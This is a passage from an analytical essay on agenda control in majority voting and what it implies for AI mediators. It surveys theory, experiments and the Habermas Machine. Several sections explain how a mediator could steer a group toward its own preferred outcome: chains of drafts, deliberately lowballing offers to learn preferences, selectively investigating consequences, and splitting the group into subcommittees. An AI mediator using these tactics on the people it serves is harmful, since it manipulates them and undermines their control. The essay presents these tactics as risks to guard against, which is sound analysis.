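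If a proposal needs *q* of *n* votes, the mediator can take everything from *n* − *q* members in each round, so it needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up, to take everything from everyone. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, this is always three rounds, however large the group. With ten voters, it takes five rounds if a proposal needs eight votes and ten rounds if it needs nine. Only a rule that gives some member a veto, such as unanimity, prevents the mediator from taking everything from everyone.

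The result depends partly on how indifferent members vote. In the example with three rounds, A and B know they will get nothing whether they pass or reject the first draft. Ali and colleagues assume that a voter who faces the same tie between two final outcomes always breaks it the same way. Without this assumption, there is an equilibrium in which A and B vote against the early drafts and the project gets only £80.

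Side payments can give the mediator the same power over questions that are not about money. If a proposal can include transfers between the members and the agenda setter (here, the mediator), any question becomes one of dividing money. The setter can then get its favorite outcome under any voting rule that gives no one a veto, without having to pay anyone in the final outcome. With local public projects, the setter has every project built, even those that cost more than they are worth, and leaves the voters with all the costs. A group can avoid this by keeping compensation out of the mediator's drafts or by having someone else set it beforehand.

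### Who decides when to stop

All these results depend on a last round that everybody can foresee. In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) study committees that have no such round and stop only when nobody can or will change the current text. They note that the EU's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80 per cent of its decisions without a final vote.

In the four-option example, a setter in such a process gets only y. Once y is the default, voters 2 and 3 reject x because they know the setter would then replace it with w, and they prefer y to w. If the setter could promise to stop at x, voters 1 and 2 would accept it. A known last round has the same effect, because the setter can make no further proposals after it.

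In an example from *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010), three players divide ten indivisible units of money. The first player, the setter, makes all the proposals and also votes. The default is (3,3,4). With a single round, the setter gets (7,3,0) with the second player's vote. If the setter can keep making proposals, the second player rejects (7,3,0), because once it passed, the setter could win the third player's vote for (10,0,0). The best division the setter can get is (4,3,3). The second player protects the third player's share out of self-interest, since the setter can easily win the vote of a player who has nothing.

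With exactly two rounds, the setter could get all ten units if indifferent players vote for its proposals. Ali and colleagues prove more generally that, with a finite number of options, adding a known round never hurts the setter, and an open-ended process is never better for it than a single round. A mediator that may always continue would therefore gain by committing in advance to a limit, such as a closing time, a cap on the number of drafts or a link between the decision and something that has a deadline.

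The group could instead end the process at random, with a small probability after each vote that it was the last. But nobody can be allowed to learn in advance which vote will be last, because with three rounds' notice a setter could again take everything in a division problem under simple majority rule.

Open-ended bargaining protects members only under certain conditions, however. Diermeier and Fong assume a finite set of options and rule out random proposals. They mention other equilibria in which a setter that randomizes eventually gets everything, though these disappear if the members first vote on whether to reopen the question. The protection also requires members to look ahead. If they are myopic, an open-ended process is the most dangerous kind, because the mediator can continue McKelvey's chain indefinitely.

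Ending the process at the first successful draft limits the mediator when members are myopic, but it does not protect forward-looking members. Ali and colleagues show that with forward-looking voters and a known number of rounds, the setter gets the same outcome with or without this rule. In the four-option example, the setter proposes w immediately, and voters 1 and 3 accept because they expect x otherwise.

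A final vote against the original default still limits the mediator. Only y beats z, so y is the best outcome the mediator could get. But this vote must be the last one. If the mediator can then start a new series of drafts from the text that has just passed, each series counts as one round and the mediator regains its power.

### Other proposers

Letting other people make proposals helps most when the group has an unbeaten option. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2004) studies proposers who take turns while the default changes. When an unbeaten option exists and enough people can make proposals, the group chooses it. When the group is dividing money or choosing local projects, the last proposer gets nearly everything under fairly weak conditions. Adding rival proposers may then only transfer the mediator's power to whoever proposes last.

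A group could draw the proposer by lot in each round. Gersbach and Valkanova (2026), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, analyze this for a large group, a single issue and a fixed number of rounds. They find that the group reaches the median ideal point in two rounds if it is close enough to the mean ideal point, and in a few rounds otherwise.

Suppose members' ideal budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the first of two proposers wants 70. If 70 passes, the second proposer can move the budget anywhere between 30 and 70, and the average squared distance between the final budget and 70 is about 693. If the first proposer instead proposes 50, the median, no other budget can beat it and the squared distance is 400. The first proposer therefore chooses the median out of self-interest, and the result is the same whether voters are myopic or look ahead. An AI mediator could run this procedure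 by drafting a text for whichever member is drawn by lot. The argument doesn't carry over to votes on several issues at once, because some other text can usually beat any given text.

The draw should also be hard to predict. Ali and colleagues report that when the first accepted offer ends the bargaining, even modest advance knowledge of who will have bargaining power next can let the first proposer take everything.

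Anesi and Seidmann show that in an open-ended process, having the right to propose can leave a player worse off, and that requiring a larger majority can reduce the number of texts that stay in place once the group reaches them.

Members could also form a voting bloc, which Ali and colleagues leave for future work. In the four-option example, voters 2 and 3 both prefer y to w, so they could agree to pass y and reject everything after it. But in the last round the setter would propose x, which voter 2 prefers to y. Unless the agreement is binding, voter 2 would break it, and voter 3, expecting this, would go back to supporting w.

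## Limited attention and limited knowledge

The results on looking ahead assume that members can trace each vote to its final outcome, and McKelvey's theorem assumes that they act on even the smallest gain. Real members don't reliably do either. Members who lack foresight help the mediator, because they allow the chain of votes that forward-looking members would stop. Members who ignore small gains can stop the same chain at its first step, but a patient mediator may get around this by making each change just large enough to pass.

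### How far ahead members look

Feld and Grofman (1996), in *Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"*, expect most groups to vote myopically, because few meet the conditions for looking ahead. Votes are also public in many groups, and a member who seems to vote inconsistently for tactical reasons may lose credibility.

A little foresight can be enough to stop McKelvey's chain. In the library committee, C needs to look only one vote ahead, because the second draft cuts the book budget. But C has to know what that draft will contain, and a mediator that chooses drafts as it goes doesn't have to reveal that in advance.

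Limited foresight is less of an obstacle to the favorite-improvement strategy that Ali and colleagues describe. Their reasoning also covers voters whose foresight is between myopic and fully forward-looking, if they all look equally far ahead. If all of them look one vote past the current one, they expect a text two improvements away from the default if the draft passes and one improvement away if it fails. A majority prefers the first, because each improvement beats the text before it. In the four-option example with z as the default, voters expect x if y passes and y if it fails, so voters 1 and 2 pass y. Differences in foresight can still block the strategy, as they do when voter 1 alone is myopic.

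### A minimum gain

Members may not bother to change a text for a trivial improvement. Suppose each of them votes for a draft only if it is closer to their ideal point by more than some minimum gain, *g*. The texts that no draft can beat under this rule form the epsilon-core. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, proves that the center of the yolk belongs to it whenever *g* is above *r*. With two issues, the proof can go like this:

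1. Suppose a draft moves the text from the center in some direction. Draw the line at right angles to that direction that touches the edge of the yolk ahead of the text, at distance *r* from the center.
2. The median line parallel to this one crosses or touches the yolk. At least half of the voters are therefore on the drawn line or on the center's side of it.
3. Take any of these voters whose ideal point is ahead of the center, by a distance *a*, and off to one side by a distance *b*. The voter is now at most *a* + *b* from the text. Moving straight ahead can never bring the text closer than *b*, so the voter gains at most *a*, which is at most *r*. Voters who are not ahead of the center gain nothing.
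4. At least half of the voters therefore cannot gain more than *r*, and no majority will vote for the draft.

In the library committee, *r* corresponds to one hour or £1,000, but a much smaller minimum gain would protect (1,1). No draft benefits two members together more than one near (0,1.09), which brings A and C each about 0.325 closer. If members ignored gains of less than 20 minutes or £330, nothing could replace (1,1).

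Bräuninger (2007), in *Stability in Spatial Voting Games with Restricted Preference Maximizing*, simulated committees of 3 to 101 members and found that the gain needed for stability was usually small compared with the yolk's radius, especially in larger committees. Tovey (2010), in *The Finagle Point and the Epsilon-Core*, points out that these simulations used a shortcut for computing the yolk that can understate its radius. Correcting this would only strengthen the finding.

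Not every member has to be so reluctant. *Incumbency Advantage, Voter Loyalty and the Benefit of the Doubt* (Feld and Grofman, 1991) shows that an incumbent can become unbeatable if all voters give it a very small advantage, or if a few voters give it a larger one. In the library committee, (1,1) would be safe even if C accepted any gain at all, provided A demanded 0.66 and B demanded 0.40. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Predicting Committee Behavior In Majority-Rule Voting Experiments* (Salant and Goodstein, 1989), committees often failed to choose the unbeaten option, and a theory with thresholds of this kind fitted the results well.

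However, a minimum gain protects a good text only once the group has adopted it. Suppose the members demand a gain of 0.5, which makes (1,1) safe, but the default is (−4,−4). The mediator proposes (5.3,8.3), which B and C accept, and then (5.1,−7.8), which A and B accept, because each of them gains more than 0.5. The text's distance from the center, (1,1), has gone from 7.1 to 8.5 to 9.7, and the mediator has never offered (1,1) itself.

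The minimum gain slows the mediator down. Tovey's argument implies that a successful draft can be at most 2*r* − *g* further from the center than the text it replaces. If *g* is more than 2*r*, each successful draft must be closer to the center by at least *g* − 2*r*. The majority then cannot return to a text it has replaced, and a process that starts at distance *d* ends after at most (*d* − *r*)/(*g* − 2*r*) votes, rounded up.

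For the library committee, this would require a gain of more than two hours or £2,000 from every change, which is impractical. A minimum gain is much more practical in a large group with a small yolk. For example, if 101 members' ideal points are evenly spaced around a circle, a minimum gain of 4 per cent of the circle's radius is enough. Tovey considers the assumption of myopic voting a significant weakness of these results.

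A minimum gain is also weak protection when the group is dividing money, because the mediator can pay for the votes it needs out of somebody else's share. Suppose A, B and C would get £50, £30 and £20, and each votes only for a gain of more than £5. The mediator wants the money for its own project:

| Vote | A | B | C | Project | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £50 | £30 | £20 | £0 | |
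| 1 | £0 | £35 | £25 | £40 | B and C |
| 2 | £5 | £0 | £30 | £65 | A and C |
| 3 | £10 | £5 | £0 | £85 | A and B |

The real divisions would give each supporter a penny or so more. The minimum gain saves the members about £15 of their £100.

### The cost of another round

Bräuninger interprets the minimum gain as the burden of making a decision. If another vote takes up an evening, members have good reason to refuse one that would improve the text only slightly. But this reasoning applies only if the members decide whether to hold the vote. If the mediator decides, they have already spent the evening by the time they vote, so even a tiny gain is worth having. An AI mediator that drafts in seconds and collects votes by phone also removes much of the burden, so members have less reason to stop.

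Burdensome rounds can even help the mediator if the first draft to pass ends the process. Suppose the median member wants a budget of 50 and expects a draft of 60 to pass in the next round. If waiting for that round is as bad for this member as moving the budget 5 units further from 50, the member will accept anything up to 65 now.

### A minimum change

Voters can also ignore drafts that are too similar to the current text. Feld and Grofman call this "no-quibbling" and believe many voters behave this way, though they leave the question of how many to later research. The rule concerns the distance between the two texts, regardless of how much anybody gains. Let *m* be the smallest change voters will consider.

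If *m* is more than 2*r*, no permitted draft can beat a text within *m*/2 − *r* of the center of the yolk, so such a text stays in place once adopted. Every text more than *m*/2 + *r* from the center loses to some permitted draft. Between these two distances, the result depends on where the voters' ideal points are. If *m* is 4*r*, for example, no permitted draft can beat a text inside the yolk, but some permitted draft can beat each text more than 3*r* from the center.

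The inner radius follows from how far away a winning draft can be. If a text is at distance *d* from the center, every draft that beats it is within 2*d* + 2*r* of it. When *m* is larger than 2*d* + 2*r*, voters ignore every draft that could win. The outer radius follows similarly, because there is always a winning draft at a distance of nearly 2*d* − 2*r* or more.

If *m* is below 2*r*, every text can be defeated. Each text is at least *r* away from some median line, so it loses to a draft almost 2*r* away, just short of its mirror image across that line.

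In the library committee, a minimum change of 3 units would make every text within 0.5 of (1,1) safe. The chain could not start from (1,1), because its first step is only 2 units long. But if the committee had already adopted (2.2,2.6), the mediator could continue the chain, since the remaining steps are about 5, 6 and 12 units long. Tovey proves more generally that, however large the minimum change, some groups still have majority cycles far from the center.

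Requiring a minimum change therefore protects less than requiring a minimum gain. A draft just short of the mirror image changes the text a great deal but gives its supporters almost no benefit, so only a minimum gain would block it. When the group has an unbeaten point, requiring a minimum change can also leave the text stuck up to *m*/2 away from that point. If the group has nearly agreed, the requirement would rule out small, useful corrections by the mediator.

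### A maximum change

Members might instead refuse drafts that change too much at once. Feld and colleagues calculated the effect of a cap of 6 units on each change when the yolk's radius is 1:

| Distance from the center now | Furthest possible after one vote | Outward step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4.58 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 7.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 15.39 | 0.39 |
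| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 |

The cap makes no difference at distance 2, but at distance 30 it cuts the largest outward step to a tenth of its uncapped size, because a change of 6 units can add at most 12 to the square of the distance. Getting from 2 to 30 would take at least 75 votes with the cap and at least 14 without it.

By this calculation, a patient mediator can always get further out, although going from a large distance to twice that distance takes about three times as many votes as reaching the first distance. Feld and colleagues suspected that with only two issues, the cap completely blocks outward movement at some distance. They did not expect this with three or more issues, and they did not try to prove either claim.

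A cap of 6 would hardly have affected the first three steps of the library chain. The first two are shorter than 6, and the mediator could replace the third with a slightly shorter step to (5.7,2.1), which is 4.8 from the center instead of 5.2. The fourth step would be far longer than the cap allows.

Feld and Grofman also consider a "no-skipping" rule, which forbids a draft if some text on the straight line between it and the default would beat both. All four drafts in the library chain break this rule. The first jumps from (1,1) to (2.19,2.59) over (1.6,1.8), which B and C prefer to either. Under the rule, each vote can add at most *r*² to the square of the distance from the center, so the mediator would need more than 50 votes to get as far as the chain got in four, if it could get there at all.

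A group could approximate this rule without knowing anyone's ideal point by also voting on the text halfway between the default and each draft. When a draft falls just short of the mirror image, a majority prefers the halfway text to both the default and the draft.

### Comparing every draft with the original text

Members who lose track of the revisions might compare each draft only with what they had at the start. The library chain would then stop after one vote, because (2.19,−2.58) does not beat (1,1). The limit of *d* + 2*r* for a default that never changes applies here too, however many rounds there are.

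But these members can also make the text worse for all of them by replacing (1,0) with (1,−0.9). A and B vote for the cut because they still prefer (1,−0.9) to (1,1).

On a single issue, comparing each draft with the original default is worse than myopia. Suppose the original budget is 20, the median member wants 50, and a budget of 50 has passed. The group would stay at 50 if members compared each draft with the current text, but would accept 79 if they compared it with the original. The problem is much more serious when the original default is bad, because almost any draft looks better than losing four opening hours and £4,000. A group can avoid both problems by requiring each draft to beat the current text and the original default.

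### What the mediator doesn't know about the members

The size of the yolk determines how precisely a mediator has to know the members' wishes. Martin and colleagues imagine a cautious planner who makes only changes that are certain to win. If the planner's estimate of each ideal point could be off by a distance *e*, the furthest that a draft can move the text outwards falls from 2*r* to 2(*r* − *e*). Martin and colleagues note the paradox that knowing less about the voters makes the collective choice more stable.

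If 101 members were evenly spaced around a circle, an error of 1.6 per cent of the circle's radius would be enough to keep the planner at the center. The mediator would therefore need far more precise knowledge to lead this group than to lead the library committee, though in practice its errors about different members would partly cancel out.

A mediator need not be so cautious, because a failed draft uses up only one round and the mediator learns something about the members from it. *On the Learnability of Majority Rule* (Salant, 2007) studies how well an observer can predict a small committee's choices between pairs of options from its past decisions. Exact prediction is sometimes impossible, but an observer can predict approximately after seeing relatively few random decisions. Approximate prediction could be enough for a mediator that leaves a wider margin and accepts smaller gains per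 round, but it may not be enough for McKelvey's chain, which depends on near-ties, where a small error changes the prediction.

The members can also mislead a mediator that learns from defeats, by rejecting a draft they like in order to get a better one. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, analyze this on a single issue. The proposer doesn't know what the voter wants and can keep making offers until the voter accepts one. Both sides are patient, and the voter looks ahead.

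Suppose the default budget is 0, the mediator wants 100, and the median member wants either 40 or 70. A budget just under 80 would pass in either case. A median member who wants 70 would accept 100 if the only alternative were 0, but will reject it if a draft of 80 is likely to follow, so a mediator that starts high and comes down gets only about 80.

The mediator can do better by starting low, which Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call "leapfrogging". It first proposes slightly less than 40. A median member who wants 40 accepts, but one who wants 70 rejects it because a budget of 100 would be slightly closer to 70. The rejection shows that the median member wants 70, so the mediator has no reason to offer less than 100, and 100 passes. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the median member wants 70, leapfrogging gives the mediator 85 on average (0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 100). It is better than settling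 for 80 whenever that chance is more than two-thirds.

With a wider range of possible ideal points, the model can have two very different outcomes. The mediator may compromise so quickly that the median member gets almost exactly what they want, unless their wishes are extreme. Or it may do as well as if it could commit to a whole plan in advance. The outcome depends on what both sides expect, which the paper calls a norm. Under a norm that favors the median member, being able to keep proposing can leave the mediator worse off than making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

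The result extends to a committee under majority rule if the members know each other's ideal points and the proposer learns only whether each draft passed. A mediator that sees every ballot would learn more from each defeat, so it might be worth telling the mediator only whether each draft passed.

Members may not know their own wishes, for example because nobody has worked out how longer opening hours would affect staff. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) studies this case on a single issue. Neither the proposer nor the voter knows which outcome the voter would like best, but the proposer can choose what information to produce about it. The paper finds that in its main model, a proposer that chooses this information well needs to make only one proposal. A mediator that decides which consequences of a draft to investigate would have the same kind of influence, even if everything it reported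 were true.

### What the members don't know about the drafts

A mediator may be able to lead a majority without a chain of votes if the members cannot tell what a draft would do. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) models a single vote on one issue. Voters know the default but can only guess what the setter has proposed, as often happens in referendums. In Banks's 1990 model, voters know the proposal but not the default.

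When voters cannot see the proposal, the setter proposes exactly what it wants, because a more moderate proposal would not win any more votes. Voters compare their guess about the proposal with the default. A very unpopular default is therefore likely to lose whatever the proposal contains, and the group can move to any outcome in a single vote. Rules about gains and changes are little help because the members cannot measure either.

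Voters can protect themselves with quite simple clues. One is the cost of making a proposal. Suppose the default budget is 50 and everybody knows that proposing a change is too expensive to be worth it for less than 10 units. Any proposal must then be at most 40 or at least 60, so voters who want between 45 and 55 know that they should reject it without reading it. In Lupia's laboratory experiments, this clue made a large difference to the outcomes:

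| What voters knew | Votes that matched what an informed voter would choose | Elections won by the option an informed majority would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the proposal | 67% | 55% |
| That the setter had paid to propose it | 73% | 86% |
| Everything | 95% | 92.5% |

Because an AI mediator can draft proposals with almost no effort, members cannot conclude from a draft's existence that it makes a large change or that anybody cares much about it.

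A trustworthy endorsement is a better substitute. In Lupia's model, a reliable source need only say whether the proposal is above or below the default. Voters who want less than the default then reject anything above it, and a setter cannot win if its favorite and the median voter's are on opposite sides of the default. Endorsements seem to work outside the model too. Lupia ran an exit poll on California's competing insurance initiatives in November 1988. Voters who knew who had endorsed what, but could not answer questions about the initiatives themselves, voted much like similar voters who could.

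Knowing the setter's favorite outcome helps voters even more, because they can then work out what it has proposed and vote as if they had read the text. A group that cannot check every draft should therefore at least find out what its mediator is trying to achieve, and have somebody else summarize how each draft differs from the default.

When there are several rounds, members who know the mediator's aim can also look ahead, but this will rarely protect them if there are three or more issues and enough rounds.

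## Experiments with human agenda setters

Lupia's laboratory experiments tested what voters need to know about a single proposal. Other experiments have tested the geometry of majority rule. The experimenters assign each committee member an ideal point on a map of two issues, and pay the member less the further the committee's choice is from that point. They therefore know which of any two options a majority prefers, which nobody knows in a real legislature.

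### Committees in which anyone may propose

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) reports the classic experiment of this kind, run by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott. Committees of five started from a text that none of them liked, near the edge of the map. Any member could propose a change, each proposal that passed became the new text, and the committee stopped when a majority voted to adjourn. In one series, no other option could beat one member's ideal point, and the outcomes clustered around it. In another, Fiorina and Plott moved that ideal point slightly, so that every option would lose to some other. Under McKelvey's theorem, votes could then lead anywhere, but the outcomes were only slightly more scattered. Fiorina and Plott noted that the pattern "does not explode" and wondered whether some undiscovered theory could explain it.

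Bianco and colleagues believe the uncovered set is the missing explanation. It contains 12 of the 15 outcomes in the series that had no unbeaten option. A 2006 reanalysis of most of the earlier committee experiments found more than 90 per cent of outcomes inside the set.

They then ran 103 sessions of their own, with groups of 5 or 35 and payments that fell with distance. Each group started from a text to which there was an alternative that was better for everybody. A random draw decided who could propose next, and a majority decided when to stop. Members of the small groups could send each other unlimited anonymous messages, while the large groups had little or no communication.

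| Committees | Sessions | Outcomes in the uncovered set | Including near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| 5 members, small uncovered set | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 members, larger camp on one side | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 members, larger camp on the other side | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

The perfect score is weak evidence, because the uncovered set in those sessions takes up about 64 per cent of the Pareto set, and 101 of the 103 outcomes were in the Pareto set. The small uncovered set predicted outcomes better than its 61 per cent score suggests, since it takes up only 18 per cent of the Pareto set. In the large groups, fewer than half of the outcomes were in the uncovered set, though several others were just outside it.

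Outcomes could land in the uncovered set because members anticipate later votes, or because proposals from members on every side tend to bring the text back to the middle, even if members are myopic. Bianco and colleagues tested a simple version of the second explanation, in which outcomes scatter evenly around the option with the smallest win set. They divided each map into four slices around that option and found that the outcomes fell mostly in the slices that held most of the uncovered set. However, the uncovered set leans towards the larger cluster of ideal points, so a tendency to please that cluster would produce much the same pattern.

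A sense of fairness could also draw committees to the middle. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, objects that researchers who test the uncovered set leave this out because they assume every member is purely selfish.

### When the right to propose changes hands

A single decision doesn't show whether a committee would stick with its choice. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees with Fiorina and Plott's ideal points made repeated decisions. Over time, their choices moved away from the option that no other could beat in a majority vote, and it made no noticeable difference whether such an option existed.

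A larger experiment in Cologne looked at individual proposals and votes. Its 240 participants, nearly all students, formed 48 committees of five, and each committee made 20 successive decisions on a map of 200 by 150 units. In each round, a computer randomly picked one member, who could keep the current text or put one proposal to the vote. That member had the power of Romer and Rosenthal's proposer, plus a vote. Members couldn't talk, but they could see how much each of them would earn from any text. A member's ideal point was worth 1,000 tokens, or €1, in each round, and participants earned about €16 on average.

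| Ideal points | Unbeaten option? | Average change per round | Average gap between actual and most profitable choice | Proposer's gain in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | Yes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 51 |
| Close together | No | 9.4 | 6.6 | 77 |
| Far apart | Yes | 24.9 | 23.0 | 119 |
| Far apart | No | 27.5 | 21.1 | 160 |

The text moved much more when members wanted very different things, and committees rarely stayed at the unbeaten option. Selfish members who were equally likely to propose would choose that option in about 80 per cent of rounds, because the member whose ideal point it is would propose it at the first opportunity and nothing could replace it afterwards. But the committees chose it in 15 per cent of rounds when ideal points were close together and 23 per cent when they were far apart. Only 3 of the 15 committees that reached it stayed there.

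Members earned more when they became the proposer. The last column shows the average rise in their payoff from the previous round, when somebody else was proposing. But proposers could have taken more, and they got no better at it over the 20 rounds. Two turns in a row are too few for a long chain, but members who happened to get them made little use even of those, gaining only about 10 extra tokens the second time.

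### Sole proposers

Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine had already tried to control an agenda outside the laboratory. They belonged to a large flying club that was to decide in a single meeting, by majority vote, which aircraft to have. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members had strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had their own preferences, and they arranged the agenda as a series of questions, each of which ruled out some of the remaining fleets. The club chose the kind of fleet Plott and Levine wanted.

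One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, so laboratory experiments followed. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that controlling the agenda is enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that the limits of those circumstances were still unknown.

A committee may limit the proposer's power by refusing to be as passive as the theory assumes. In William Niskanen's model of government agencies, an agency with a monopoly on proposals gets its favorite of the options that would beat the default. Eavey and Miller (1983) tested this prediction in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* and found that a proposer with a monopoly could bargain with the committee but could not impose its favorite. The Cologne proposers also gained from their position, but less than the theory allowed.

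A chair's power also depends on who may end the process. In another experiment, groups of five used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements of ideal points. It made little difference whether the group voted to adjourn or stopped after a fixed time. But when the chair decided when to adjourn, the chair got better outcomes, and voting could go on for more than three times as many rounds. An AI mediator that can always ask for another vote would have the same advantage and, unlike a human chair, would not get tired.

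A chair who controls only the order of the votes can gain much less. In one experiment, groups voted on a series of separate yes-or-no proposals, and each member had a bonus vote to use on one of them. The chair's control of the order made almost no difference to anyone's earnings. None of the proposals replaced another, so the chair had no chain of votes to exploit.

Experimenters have also compared agenda control with expertise. An outsider with a monopoly on either information or proposals could lead a committee away from the option that would otherwise have won, but having both monopolies did not necessarily help more than one. Agenda control made bargaining between the outsider and the committee combative, which may have made members less willing to trust the outsider's information. An AI mediator often has both kinds of influence, so members who feel steered by it may also stop believing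 what it tells them.

### Steering a group by dividing it

A designer can steer a group without making any proposals. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) studied groups of ten students who had to choose one of 15 options. The designer split each group into two subcommittees of five and decided who sat on each and which options each considered. Each subcommittee chose one option by majority vote, and the whole group then voted between those two options.

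One of the 15 options would have beaten every other in a vote of the whole group, but the designer wanted a different one. A designer can keep the group's favorite out of the final vote by giving it to a subcommittee in which most members prefer something else. The other subcommittee must then choose an option that loses to the designer's target. The group chose the target in 27 of 30 decisions, whereas a random choice would hit it about once in 15. Participants earned about $51 for a two-hour session, or $1.70 per decision. They could not talk to each other and did not know the designer's aim. When Plott and Merlob asked them afterwards, they did not regard the process as unfair.

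In other sessions, only the chair of each subcommittee could second a motion. Any member could propose one, but it came to a vote only if the chair seconded it, and the chair could wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to allow next. This comes close to real-time agenda control, although the chair also had a vote and could only block proposals made by others.

A subcommittee should then stop only at an option that the chair and a majority would not agree to replace. The setter that Ali and colleagues describe gets stuck at the same kind of option. If the chair's favorite is the only such option, the problem is manipulable and the chair should always get that favorite.

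| Options at which the subcommittee could get stuck | Decisions | Chair's favorite won |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chair's favorite | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| The favorite and one other | 24 | 14 (58%) |
| The favorite and two others | 18 | 5 (28%) |

The pattern supports the theory, even though the chairs were inexperienced students who didn't know what the other members wanted. Committees that ended on an option they should have replaced usually did so because somebody had voted to stop before trying a better one.

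The designers' 90 per cent success rate is not directly comparable with the chairs' much lower one, because the two groups had different tools. Still, most experiments put amateurs in charge of the agenda, so they may understate what a skilled setter can do. A mediator that can estimate members' preferences and calculate the effect of each division is more like Plott and Merlob than like their chairs.

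### Fairness and talk

Fairness clearly influenced the Cologne committees. In a quarter of all decisions, proposers chose a text that paid them less than the current one. Most of these proposals came from the four members whose ideal points were better placed. The member who was usually worst off made most of the requests for more than a selfish majority would accept. Proposals were more likely to pass if they raised the group's total earnings or those of its worst-off member, regardless of their effect on the majority.

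Members seem less willing to punish a setter for using the agenda selfishly. Fischbacher and Schudy found that chairs who could choose the order of votes did so in their own interest, and that the other members did little to retaliate.

The difference may be partly due to what members could see. In Cologne, everybody knew how much each text would pay everybody else. Plott and Merlob's participants saw only their own rankings and the record of motions and votes, so they could not tell whether an outcome was unfair to somebody. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, but they suggest that a mediated group should let its members know how each draft affects the others. Otherwise, if the mediator collects everybody's wishes in private, only the mediator will have the information to show that a member keeps losing.

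The effect of talk is harder to judge. Bianco and colleagues' small groups, which could talk freely, ended in the uncovered set more often than their large groups, but group size and the arrangement of ideal points also differed. The Cologne committees moderated their demands without talking, so talk cannot be the only thing that restrains setters.

### Do members look ahead?

Herzberg and Wilson (1988) point out in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* that theorists commonly assume decision makers such as legislators and school board members vote strategically. The students in Plott and Merlob's experiment rarely did. They cast 1,422 of their 1,505 votes, or 94.5 per cent, for whichever of the two options they liked better. Of the other 83 votes, 60 were for the starting option, which everybody liked least. The students who cast them may have wanted to keep that option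 in place until a better replacement came along, but they never blocked a change this way.

These students could not have looked ahead reliably, because they didn't know each other's preferences. The Cologne participants did know them, and about 90 per cent of their votes still went to the text that paid them more in the current round. But they were paid separately for each round and didn't know who would propose next, so taking more money now was often sensible. Neither experiment shows how members would vote if they knew exactly what a permanent setter wanted and how many rounds were left.

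No published experiment seems to have tested Ali and colleagues' theory under those conditions. Their four-option example, with three rounds and z as the default, would make a good test because the first vote would show whether members look ahead. Voters 2 and 3 would pass the first draft if everyone were myopic, but voters 1 and 3 would pass it if everyone looked ahead. The setter should get its favorite in either case, so experimenters could not tell the two apart from the final outcome alone.

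A test with three or more issues would be even more useful. The experiments with maps all used two issues, which is too few for the theory to guarantee that setters get their favorite outcome, so human setters' failure to get everything they want does not refute the theory.

### More than one setter

Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, studied three-person committees that received proposals from more than one agency and concluded that duplicating an agency's functions was not enough to guarantee competition. Similarly, if a group used two AI mediators as a check on each other, the mediators might cooperate instead of competing.

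Dividing the issues between setters is also less secure than it looks. In *Subcommittee Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1995) found that setters who controlled separate issues bargained with each other across those issues. A group that votes separately on opening hours and books could therefore still face a package if the people or systems drafting the two texts can make deals.

### Evidence from Congress

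Legislatures have experienced agenda setters and much higher stakes, but nobody knows what the same legislators would have decided without those setters. As Bianco and colleagues explain, an outcome that suits the majority party may be due to its leaders' control of the agenda or simply to the party having enough votes. The comparison of Oregon's school budgets before and after the safety net largely avoids this problem. For Congress, Bianco and colleagues estimate senators' ideal points and use the uncovered set to predict what would happen without agenda control.

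In 1974 the US Senate debated the renewal of federal aid to schools. The leaders of the Democratic majority proposed a bill that was very liberal on both the amount of aid and racial integration. The Senate amended it several times, and the final text was far more conservative on race. That text is estimated to lie within the uncovered set of the whole Senate but outside that of the Democrats alone, so the leaders could not keep the outcome where their own party would have put it.

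The leaders had written the opening text, but other senators could amend it by simple majority. The case suggests that drafting first gives a setter little power unless the setter can also keep rival drafts from coming to a vote. It cannot be used to measure the leaders' power to keep a bill off the floor, because such a bill leaves no votes to study.

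## What existing AI mediators control

Senate leaders lost control of the school-aid bill because other senators could put their own texts to a vote. An AI mediator's power similarly depends on who writes the drafts, who removes some before anyone votes, what a draft has to beat, and who ends the process. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine and a coalition mediator tested on simulated voters differ on almost all of these points. In a third system, Habermolt, AI programs also vote on people's behalf.

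### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe a mediator made of two language models. One writes draft statements. The other, called a reward model, reads a member's written opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in five steps:

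1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The first model writes a number of candidate statements, for example 32. The second predicts each member's ranking of them, and the machine uses these predicted ballots to hold a simulated election.
3. The members see only statements that did well in the simulation. They rank these themselves, which produces a first winner.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the first winner. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements and filters them in the same way.
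5. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

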